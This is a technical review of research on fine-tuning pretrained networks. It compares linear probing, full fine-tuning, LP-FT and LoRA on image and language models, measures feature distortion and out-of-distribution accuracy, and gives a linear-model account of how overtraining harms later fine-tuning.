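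The experiments on CIFAR-10, Living-17 and the similar Entity-30 used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained with MoCo-v2, which trains a network without labels to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. The FMoW experiments used a MoCo backbone pretrained on satellite images. The DomainNet and ImageNet experiments used CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions.

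The experiments used six learning rates for each task, except ImageNet, which had three. ID validation images were used to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. The results are averages over three runs, except on ImageNet, where each learning rate was run once. Linear probing fitted a regularised logistic regression to the frozen features.

On ID images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, linear probing 82.9% and LP-FT 85.7%. On OOD images, probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten sets:

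| Fine-tuned on | OOD test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Gain from probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar objects from another collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of the same categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| Living-17 | new subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
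| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |
| FMoW | other continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that mislead classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
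| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 |

Most of the average gain comes from three shifts: DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Without them, it falls from 6.9 points to 1.2. All three use CLIP backbones, which were pretrained on a great variety of images, so this fits the theory's condition that the pretrained features must be good. However, DomainNet is a doubtful example of a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because full fine-tuning was also less accurate than probing on its ID images (84.5% against 89.4%).

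LP-FT had the highest OOD average, 68.9%, and was the best method or statistically tied with the best on every shift. Its advantage over full fine-tuning remained when ID accuracy was equal. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 checkpoints with the same ID accuracy of 97.2%, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

### Testing the theory's conditions

The theory predicts that full fine-tuning will do worse than probing on OOD data even with early stopping. To test this, Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning by accuracy on the OOD test images, and chose the regularisation for probing the same way. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing. The prediction held on average and for seven of the ten shifts, but fine-tuning overtook probing on FMoW (40.2% against 37.1%) and nearly caught up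 on STL (86.0% against 86.5%).

Replacing the Living-17 backbone with MoCo-v1, an older one whose ImageNet accuracy was about 10% lower, reduced OOD accuracy from 82% to 66% for probing but only from 78% to 71% for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning now did better. CIFAR-10.1 tests the other condition, that OOD images must differ greatly from ID ones. Full fine-tuning beat probing there by almost ten points, and LP-FT beat both with 93.5%.

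The theorem is compatible with both reversals but does not predict them, because its lower bound on the error of fine-tuning doesn't determine which method performs better when the theorem's conditions fail.

Other ways of protecting the features also helped on Living-17. In this comparison, full fine-tuning scored 77.7% on OOD images and probing scored 82.2%. Making the head's learning rate ten times larger raised fine-tuning to 80.4%, closing 60% of the gap, and penalizing changes to the backbone's weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%. With CLIP backbones, however, LP-FT scored slightly lower than probing on OOD images, at 77.0% against 78.6% for a ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for a vision transformer.

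### How far the features moved

Kumar and colleagues also measured the average distance between each image's features before and after fine-tuning, using images held out from training:

| Task | Full fine-tuning, ID | Full fine-tuning, OOD | OOD as a share of ID | LP-FT, ID | LP-FT, OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
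| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |

The theory predicts that ID features move further than OOD features, and this held after full fine-tuning in every task except FMoW. But in Living-17 the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID features, whereas in the linear model, directions outside the training span do not move at all.

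This result rules out the simple picture that fine-tuning changes ID features and leaves OOD features where they were. It does not refute the linear model, in which features stay fixed only along directions orthogonal to every training input. A photograph of a polar bear has a lot in common with photographs of black bears, so much of it can lie inside the span of the training inputs. Suppose that all inputs have length 1, that ID inputs lie inside this span, and that features move equally far along every direction in it. A ratio of 0.89 then means that the part of each OOD input inside the span has length 0.89. The part outside has length 0.46, which is large enough for distortion to occur. But nobody measured this overlap, and the overlap between raw pixels would not be the relevant one in a nonlinear network.

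The predicted ordering is also weak evidence. If fine-tuning stretched every feature vector by the same percentage, longer vectors would move further without any distortion. ID features 13% longer than OOD features would be enough to produce the Living-17 difference. Distortion can also occur when ID and OOD features move equal distances but in different directions. On FMoW, the OOD features moved further than the ID features, yet full fine-tuning still did worse than probing on OOD images in the main comparison.

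The difference between the two training methods is much larger. LP-FT moved ID features 17 times less than full fine-tuning on Living-17 and about a thousand times less on DomainNet. The theory predicts that LP-FT will move features less, but its better starting head may not be the only cause. LP-FT also tended to reach its best ID accuracy at lower learning rates, and on ImageNet Kumar and colleagues searched a range ten times lower for its fine-tuning stage.

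### How long to train the head

Ren and colleagues varied the length of probing from 0 to 200 epochs, then fine-tuned the whole network. These are some of their test accuracies, where "best length" is the one with the highest validation accuracy:

| Pretraining | New task | Training accuracy of the probe | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 labels | Flowers (102 species) | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
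| MoCo on ImageNet | Flowers | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet labels | Flowers | 85.8 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| MoCo on ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 56.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet labels | STL | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

The best intermediate length beat both extremes in all nine image settings, but its margin over the better extreme was below one point in seven of them, and the table has no error bars. An intermediate length is therefore worth trying, but the gain is usually small.

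The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Ren and colleagues suggest that features learned from CIFAR-10 are far from optimal for other tasks and need strong adaptation, which long probing prevents by using up the initial energy. But this probe still misclassified 93% of its training images, so most of the energy must have remained, and a shortage of it can't explain the 17-point fall in accuracy. The head's direction and length are better explanations, since heads that make the same predictions can lead to very different features in the linear model.

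### The four measures in trained networks

Ren and colleagues tracked the distance, length, dot product and cosine of the features across many backbones and tasks. The calculation uses squared loss and the initial prediction q₀, but the networks were trained on cross-entropy, and the horizontal axis of each plot is probing time. A predicted peak at half the label therefore has no definite position on the plots, and only the shapes of the curves can be tested. Ren and colleagues acknowledge both differences and add that data augmentation, noise and learning-rate schedules can change the curves.

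As predicted, longer probing generally reduced the distance and raised the cosine. The length and the dot product often rose and then fell. The results were most regular for backbones pretrained on labels.

The curves were sometimes irregular with BYOL and SimCLR, two methods of pretraining without labels. Some runs combined a very large dot product with a very small cosine, which is possible only if the features became much longer. These extreme values made the predicted rise and fall hard to see. Ren and colleagues suspect that a random head disturbs the features more when pretraining did not involve classification. The fixed-kernel approximation, which is least reliable for barely trained heads, may also contribute to the irregularity.

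Ren and colleagues tested whether the features still fitted the same heads in a small experiment on handwritten digits. They pretrained a network with four hidden layers on MNIST, then fine-tuned seven copies, each after a different length of probing, on 3,000 rotated and enlarged images of three digits. They then paired every fine-tuned backbone with every head, 49 combinations in all, without further training. Backbones from runs with little or no probing worked poorly with heads from other runs, but after longer probing most combinations worked well.

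This confirms that short probing leads to larger changes, but does not show that those changes are harmful. Rotating the feature space would also make an old head fail. Boursier and Flammarion avoided this problem by fitting a new head.

### Softer labels and larger heads

Probing time changes the accuracy, direction and length of the head together. Label smoothing allows a cleaner test of energy. Ren and colleagues took a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels and probed it on STL until the head classified every training image correctly. They used either the original labels or softened ones:

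| Labels in probing | Labels in fine-tuning | Squared distance moved | 1 − cosine | Validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | original | 6.7 | 0.017 | 97.6 |
| softened | original | 9.3 | 0.055 | 97.9 |
| softened | softened | 7.4 | 0.026 | 97.7 |
| original | softened | 13.9 | 0.085 | 97.0 |

As the theory predicts, the features moved further in both cases where the labels changed between the two stages. One of these changes raised accuracy and the other lowered it, so the amount of movement does not determine whether accuracy improves. The differences in accuracy are very small. With the CIFAR-10 backbone on Flowers, softened labels reduced accuracy from 44.0% to 42.3%.

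Larger heads are a test in the opposite direction, because they can fit the training images better and leave less energy. On DomainNet sketches, replacing the linear head with a two-layer one raised the training accuracy of the probe from 78.2% to 94.9%. The squared distance then fell from 4.75 to 4.21, 1 − cosine fell from 0.142 to 0.110, and validation accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 61.5% to 63.8%. (The paper's main text labels this backbone as supervised, but the appendix lists the same numbers under SimCLR.)

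The appendix has twelve such comparisons, covering four backbones and three DomainNet styles. In eleven, the larger head fitted the training images better and the features turned less. In the twelfth, it fitted them slightly worse and the features turned more. These results strongly support the link between energy and feature change. However, accuracy after fine-tuning improved in only three of the twelve comparisons, all with the SimCLR backbone.

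### Shortcuts as a second explanation

*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) argued that feature distortion is only part of the problem. Neural networks also tend to learn the simplest signal that predicts the labels, even if that signal is unreliable on other data.

Feature change was measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of images under two sets of features. CKA equals 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling, so it ignores some changes that a distance between the features would include.

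| Task | OOD accuracy: probing | OOD accuracy: full fine-tuning | OOD accuracy: LP-FT | CKA after full fine-tuning | CKA after LP-FT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The DomainNet and Living-17 results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat probing on both OOD sets, including STL, where Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse with the same type of backbone. Training details can therefore change which method does better when the difference is small. On DomainNet and Living-17, LP-FT also needed very low learning rates and frozen batch-normalisation parameters, so its success there came mostly from staying close to the linear probe.

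To isolate simplicity bias, Trivedi and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 image to a handwritten digit. The CIFAR-10 image determined the label, but in most or all of the training pairs the digit also matched the class. They tested on STL images with random digits. When 95% of the training pairs matched, probing scored 79.1%, full fine-tuning 60.2% and LP-FT 84.2%. When all of them matched, the scores were 77.0%, 27.0% and 75.5%. Full fine-tuning had come to rely on the digits, since it scored about 98% or higher throughout when the test digits matched too.

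This explanation overlaps with feature distortion, as a two-layer linear example shows. Let the first input coordinate be the object and the second the digit, with target (1, 0) and a perfect one-feature backbone B = (1, 0). The only training input is (1, 3), with label 1, so the digit always accompanies the object and is three times as strong. Probing learns v = 1 and recovers the target. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 makes the backbone respond to the digit, which it initially ignored. The full model's weights end at (0.57, 0.14), and the digit contributes 0.43 of the training prediction. On (1, −3), where the digit's sign is reversed, the model predicts 0.14 instead of 1.

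Simplicity bias still differs from distortion, because a nonlinear network may find a signal easy to learn for reasons other than its strength. Trivedi and colleagues also trained the probe to keep its predictions stable under small worst-case changes to the features. When they used this probe for LP-FT on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.0%, and accuracy on one set of corrupted images rose from 69.2% to 74.4%. CKA stayed at about 0.78, so a smaller overall change in features can't explain the improvement. On Living-17, where ordinary LP-FT hardly changed the features, the modified probe made almost no difference.

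### Later tests of LP-FT

The 2022 and 2023 experiments mostly used ResNet-50 backbones. Much recent work uses larger vision transformers and often updates only part of the network. The case for LP-FT now depends on which method it is compared with.

Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, tested LP-FT in federated learning, where clients such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client then fine-tunes the shared model on its own images. Compared with full fine-tuning, LP-FT raised accuracy on other clients' data from 42.5% to 57.5% on DomainNet and from 67.9% to 82.8% on a set of digits in five styles. On chest X-rays the gain was only 1.3 points. Probing helped even though the shared model's head was already trained rather than randomly initialized.

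On DomainNet, larger feature changes accompanied larger losses of accuracy on other clients' data. On the digits, Chen and colleagues also held the training loss near fixed levels by reversing the gradient whenever the loss fell too low. LP-FT still did better on other clients' data, so fitting the local images less closely does not fully explain its advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to smaller feature changes, but they did not hold those changes fixed in this experiment.

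The paper also gives a theorem for the two-layer linear model with a perfect backbone. Each client's ideal head consists of a part that all clients share and one entry of size λ in its own position. The theorem concludes that, after one gradient step, LP-FT has no higher loss across all clients than full fine-tuning. As stated, this conclusion can't be right for small learning rates. The shared head starts with an average loss of λ²/2. Probing on one client's data fits that client exactly and raises the average to λ²(1 − 1/C), where C is the number of clients. For 50 clients this is 0.98λ², and the fine-tuning step then changes nothing because no error is left on that client's data. One small step of full fine-tuning leaves the loss near λ²/2. The experiments are much better evidence for LP-FT than this theorem.

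*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) concludes, in contrast, that LP-FT is "generally ineffective" for most fine-tuning of large vision transformers. With few training images, changing the whole network often reduced accuracy, even after probing. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues compared LP-FT with other ways of fine-tuning the backbone, and their main comparison did not include a frozen backbone. LP-FT can be safer than full fine-tuning and still be worse than keeping a strong backbone frozen, as it was for the CLIP backbones on Living-17.

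Intermediate layers sometimes provide better frozen features than the last layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compares linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers and finds that when the new data differ from the pretraining data, intermediate features degrade less than final-layer ones. Ren and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023. Resetting the last few layers of a SimCLR backbone and training them as part of the head raised accuracy on rough line drawings from 59.7% to 68.1%, but the same change slightly reduced accuracy with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels. The linear model has only one layer of features, so it can't predict where to divide a deep network into backbone and head.

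### Feature change in CLIP models

Full fine-tuning still changes the features of newer networks a great deal. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found that it reduced CKA with the original CLIP features to 0.40. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries correspond to recognisable concepts, but only 19% of the original ones survived fine-tuning. A rotation of feature space could also make the old dictionary fail, but it wouldn't change CKA, so rotation alone can't explain the change in the features.

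Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks raised CKA to 0.83 and feature overlap to 43%. Penalizing the squared distance that features move kept CKA at 1.00, but a third of the dictionary features still changed, so fine-tuning can change features even when CKA rounds to 1. Morelli and colleagues report that such penalties recover most of the robustness that fine-tuning loses.

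*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested whether feature change predicts a loss of general ability. CLIP can classify images without task-specific training by comparing them with written class names, and fine-tuning on one task usually weakens this ability on others. In 48 fine-tuning runs on satellite images and pet breeds, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how much of their CIFAR-100 accuracy the networks kept. The correlation was 0.95 on two further tasks that Xia had set aside for confirmation. CKA after the first of six epochs predicted the final ranking just as well.

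These runs differed in learning rate and training method, both of which affect feature change and forgetting, so the correlation does not establish that one causes the other. The study is also small and covers a single model family. But it does show that the size of the weight change is not enough to judge how much a network has forgotten. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet the network kept 84% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22% after full fine-tuning.

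LoRA changed the features less than full fine-tuning and preserved more of CLIP's general ability, but it was sometimes less accurate on the new task. On satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41% of CLIP's CIFAR-100 accuracy, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86%. On traffic signs, full fine-tuning reached 94.6% and kept 7%, while LoRA reached 80.8% and kept 67%.

Larger feature changes can accompany better performance on the new task. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) measures feature change in a model that answers questions about images using five image networks at once. Correct answers were associated with features that stayed close to their pretrained values in some of these networks, and with larger changes in others. The larger changes apparently helped because fine-tuning had moved those features towards details of documents and object boundaries that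 the questions required.

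## Measurements on language models

Tomihari and Sato tested the linear theory directly on language models by measuring how far features move. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer linear model to explain why longer pretraining can lead to a worse fine-tuned model. They measured accuracy and perplexity, which test the theory only indirectly, because many different changes in the features could produce the same loss of accuracy.

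### How far the features moved

Tomihari and Sato used RoBERTa-base, a Transformer with about 125 million weights, and 13 text classification datasets. These included RTE, where the task is to decide whether one passage implies another, and BoolQ, where it is to answer yes-or-no questions. They fitted the probes with regularised logistic regression. For all other training they used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

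The table gives the distance between features before and after fine-tuning for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LP-FT | Probing, then LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB | 21.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| RTE | 21.2 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 22.3 | 15.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| MRPC | 21.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| SST-2 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| WSC | 9.1 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

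The initial size of the tangent kernel implies that the pretrained features had a length of about 11.5. Full fine-tuning therefore usually moved them by nearly twice their length, which is far outside the lazy regime. LP-FT moved them by 16% to 29% of their length on most datasets.

In the image experiments, LP-FT often used a lower learning rate than full fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference in how far the features moved. In the language model experiments, the two methods used the same learning rate on RTE, BoolQ, WiC, MRPC and SST-2, and LP-FT took more steps per epoch because its batches were smaller. The features still moved 3 to 11 times less with LP-FT than with full fine-tuning. On CB and the Amazon review dataset, LP-FT's learning rate was ten times lower, so those comparisons are weaker evidence.

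Some of the distances from the pretrained features are small because training failed. LoRA scored 50.9% on SST-2 and 68.4% on MRPC in all five runs, which is the accuracy of giving every text the more common label. After probing, LoRA reached 94.2% on SST-2 and 87.8% on MRPC. On WSC, no method did better than always choosing the more common label, so that row is weak evidence about successful fine-tuning.

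Tomihari and Sato also report the cosine similarity between the features of different texts. On Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.996 to 0.69 under full fine-tuning and was 0.999 under LP-FT. The pretrained features of different texts are thus nearly parallel, and full fine-tuning spreads them apart. Because this similarity doesn't compare a text's new features with its old ones, it doesn't measure how far any one text's features turned.

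### The length of the head

Probing made the head much longer, as expected from the analysis of cross-entropy. Its length rose from 0.8 to 11 on MRPC and from 0.95 to 121 on Amazon reviews. Full fine-tuning barely changed the head's length. The exception was WSC, where the features were useless to a linear head and regularisation shrank the head almost to zero.

The part of the tangent kernel that comes from training the backbone, F, should grow roughly as the square of the head's length. Tomihari and Sato's measurements on four datasets allow a check:

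| Dataset | Growth in head length | Growth in F expected from the square | Measured growth in F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB | 26 times | 680 times | 520 times |
| RTE | 40 times | 1,600 times | 290 times |
| BoolQ | 16 times | 260 times | 360 times |
| WiC | 40 times | 1,600 times | 5,400 times |

The rule gets the rough scale right but is off by up to a factor of five. This is unsurprising because F also depends on the head's direction, which probing changes too.

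For full fine-tuning from a random head, the kernel implies that the backbone should supply only about 20% of the first change in the scores, and the head the rest. But in the runs, the head's norm barely changed, while the features moved a long way.

Adam is a likely reason. The kernel describes plain gradient descent, in which weights with larger gradients move further at each step. Adam moves all weights by similar amounts, and the backbone has vastly more weights than the head. On CB, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and about 150 steps, a head weight could move by roughly 0.0075 at most. A typical head weight starts at about 0.02, and probing multiplied the head's norm by 26. The head could not have grown that much during full fine-tuning, so most of the change in the model's outputs had to come from the backbone.

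Tomihari and Sato also changed the head's length directly, multiplying it by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Longer heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case, whether the head was random or probed, although CB did not follow the pattern clearly. The result is more convincing for random heads, because lengthening a random head makes its predictions more confident and so tends to raise the initial energy, which on its own should increase the feature changes.

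The linear formula for one training example instead predicts that, for a fixed energy, movement first rises with the head's length and then falls, with the peak in these networks at about twice the length of a random head. Adam may again explain why the initial rise is missing, because it cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so a longer head doesn't cause larger steps.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

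Tomihari and Sato prove that LoRA multiplies F by about σ²r in the linear model. LoRA replaces the backbone B₀ with B₀ + UA, where U starts at zero and A is a random matrix with r rows and entries of variance σ². While U is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so only U changes at first. The dot product xᵀx′ in F then becomes (Ax)ᵀ(Ax′), which is roughly σ²r xᵀx′ because a random matrix approximately preserves dot products up to a constant factor.

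(The printed error bound omits a factor of σ²r that appears in the proof. This matters when σ²r is small, because the printed bound then allows errors larger than F itself.)

The experiments used r = 8, which is too small for the proof to guarantee the prediction, but the results still agreed with it well. In eight comparisons, on four datasets with and without probing, F under LoRA was between 0.14% and 0.21% of its size under full fine-tuning, even though the size of F varied by a factor of about 6,000 across them. The singular values of the two versions of F also had similar distributions. This is the closest quantitative agreement between the linear model and a Transformer in these experiments.

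LoRA and full fine-tuning can train differently even when their kernels are similar. F is about 500 times smaller for LoRA, so LoRA needs a much higher learning rate to change the features as much. Tomihari and Sato used rates 20 to 100 times higher on these four datasets. After probing, the two methods moved the features by similar amounts on most datasets, but without probing, LoRA usually moved them less.

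### Feature change and accuracy

Tomihari and Sato trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets, Dynasent, SemEval and SST-5. This shows whether smaller feature changes lead to better OOD accuracy. The OOD columns are averages over the three datasets:

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID feature distance | OOD feature distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 49.8 | 0 | 0 |
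| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 56.4 | 19.4 | 17.7 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 57.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 88.2 | 54.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, the opposite of the average result for images. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 points, less than the usual variation between runs, even though it moved the features about one-eighth as much. LoRA had the highest OOD accuracy, although it moved the features more than three times as much as LP-FT. Adding a probing stage to LoRA reduced the movement but lowered OOD accuracy by 3.5 points. Small feature changes were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good OOD accuracy here.

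The ratio of OOD to ID movement is similar to that in the image networks. Features moved 87% to 95% as far on the three OOD datasets as on Amazon reviews under full fine-tuning, and 58% to 75% as far under LoRA. The linear model again predicts smaller movement on OOD data, but nobody measured how much the datasets overlap.

Tomihari and Sato argue that LP-FT learns more robust features. As evidence, they say that Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, is higher on OOD data for LP-FT than for full fine-tuning. In their results, the ratio is higher for LP-FT only on Dynasent (2.20 against 2.03). It is lower on SemEval (1.45 against 1.49) and SST-5 (20.2 against 22.6).

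On ordinary test data, the frozen features were often inadequate. On RTE, probing scored 57.7%, full fine-tuning 74.7% and LP-FT 76.8%. LP-FT gained 19 points over probing while moving the features by less than a third of their length. Kumar and colleagues' proposition about perfect features does not cover this case. Across the eight GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets, LP-FT scored higher than full fine-tuning on five, lower on two and the same on one. The gap was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on SST-2 (94.5% against 92.4%). On PubMed 20k, a set of medical abstracts, full fine-tuning, LP-FT and LoRA all scored about 87%.

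A long head can also make a classifier overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On BoolQ it was 18.9% after LP-FT and 13.6% after full fine-tuning, but on RTE the two were almost equal, at 21.7% and 21.2%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on validation data, reduced the error after LP-FT to 2.4% on BoolQ and 5.5% on RTE. It helped much less on CB, where only 25 validation examples were available. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

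### When a fixed kernel may be enough

The large feature changes in these experiments seem to conflict with Ren's statement that language models' features often stay almost static during fine-tuning. The difference may come from how the task is posed. Tomihari and Sato cite 2023 work by Malladi and colleagues, which found that prompt-based fine-tuning behaves as a fixed tangent kernel predicts. A prompt turns classification into predicting a missing word, so the pretrained word-prediction layer can serve as the head. Training then starts with a head that already suits the features, and often with better predictions. Tomihari and Sato instead attached a new random head, the situation the distortion theory describes.

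Their own experiments with fixed kernels are less informative about this question. They fitted classifiers directly with the kernel from the start of fine-tuning, using at most 250 examples. On RTE, BoolQ and WiC, the full kernel had test accuracies of 51% to 61%, well below the fine-tuned networks. But the networks had trained on thousands of examples, so the gap doesn't measure the error of the fixed-kernel approximation. Probing beforehand raised the kernel's test accuracy on CB and BoolQ and lowered it on RTE and WiC.

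### A linear model of long pretraining

Springer and colleagues studied how the length of pretraining affects fine-tuning. Developers now often train small models on far more text than would be optimal for a fixed computing budget, because small models are cheap to run. The prediction loss keeps falling with more pretraining, but the weights may become more fragile. Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where additional pretraining makes a model worse after a later change to its weights.

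The model is a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d features and d outputs. It starts from tiny weights, so during pretraining it learns the modes of the task one after another, strongest first. In the idealised version, the network at the nth stage has learned the n strongest modes perfectly and the others not at all. The pretraining loss is then the sum of σ² over the unlearned modes, where σ is a mode's strength.

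Suppose someone now adds independent random noise of variance γ² to every weight. A learned mode has a strength of √σ in each layer, and each layer amplifies the noise in the other. This adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. Learning the mode also removes σ² from the loss, so the net effect is

σ(2dγ² − σ).

Learning a mode is worthwhile only if σ is greater than 2dγ². The weaker a mode is, the less sensitivity it adds, but its benefit shrinks even faster. More pretraining therefore always helps if all the modes are above this threshold, but each additional mode learned below it makes the noisy network worse.

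Fine-tuning works differently. Springer and colleagues assume that the new task has the same modes with different strengths, and that modes which pretraining missed stay at zero. Fine-tuning then changes each learned strength from σ to a new value τ. Learning one more mode during pretraining changes the pretraining loss after fine-tuning by

(τ − σ)² − σ²,

which is positive when τ is more than twice σ. (Their theorem requires a factor of four, which leaves room for approximation errors.)

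For example, let the pretraining strengths be 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the fine-tuning strengths 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, with a noise variance of 0.1:

| Modes learned in pretraining | Pretraining loss | Pretraining loss after noise | Pretraining loss after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.25 | 9.09 | 5.25 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.69 | 2.25 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6.49 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
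| 4 | 0 | 6.64 | 5.50 | 0 |

The original network improves at every stage. It performs best with three modes after noise is added, and performs best on the old task with two modes after fine-tuning.

A penalty on changes to the function can delay the damage. With a penalty of strength λ, each learned mode ends at (τ + λσ)/(1 + λ), and an additional mode does harm only if τ is more than 2 + λ times σ. With λ = 1, the best stopping point in the example moves from two modes to three. The price is a worse fit to the new task: with all four modes learned, the fine-tuning loss rises from 0 to 1.375. (The formal theorem in the appendix reverses the effect of λ on the stopping point, but its proof supports the version given here.)

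### What the linear explanation leaves out

In this model, the harm comes from strengthening minor modes too much. Forgetting them can waste additional pretraining but cannot make it harmful. If fine-tuning erases a mode completely, τ is zero, the formula above gives zero, and the network is exactly as good at the old task as if it had never learned that mode.

The result also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. A network that starts from tiny weights never has modes of exactly zero strength, so in a long enough fine-tuning run the near-zero ones would grow too. Every starting point would then end at the same function, so the length of pretraining would no longer matter. The theorem excludes this by requiring the initial weights to be extremely small relative to the number of fine-tuning steps. It also requires batch sizes that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

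Longer pretraining always improves the fit to the new task in this model (last column of the table). The model can explain why a fine-tuned network loses general ability, but not why it gets worse at the task it was fine-tuned on.

### Evidence from OLMo

Springer and colleagues first tested OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and published pretraining checkpoints. They fine-tuned six checkpoints, taken after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and chose the learning rate separately for each. For instruction tuning they used Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests with preferred answers.

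The model improved throughout pretraining when tested without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and question answering, and performed at roughly the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

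Fine-tuning the model to answer questions about images gave different results. With more pretraining, scores on the image tasks kept rising, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell. The linear model predicts this combination, but it does not predict the lower AlpacaEval score after instruction tuning, because AlpacaEval measures the task that fine-tuning was meant to improve.

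These comparisons rely on a few checkpoints from a single pretraining run. The learning rate fell during that run, so the checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text seen. Under the same fine-tuning and evaluation set-ups, the larger OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of tokens per weight, this model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the point where OLMo-1B began to deteriorate. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would deteriorate then.

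### Controlled tests on smaller models

To remove the problem of the changing learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

In the first experiment, random noise was added to the weights of each model. The noise was scaled to each layer's weights as they were before pretraining, so that every model received the same amount. The resulting increase in perplexity grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. As pretraining increased, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, and the rise started earlier when more noise was added, as in the linear model.

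The same happened under fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. How far the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining. Models pretrained for longer therefore lost more of their ability to predict web text for about the same change in weights. This agrees with Xia's finding that the size of a weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

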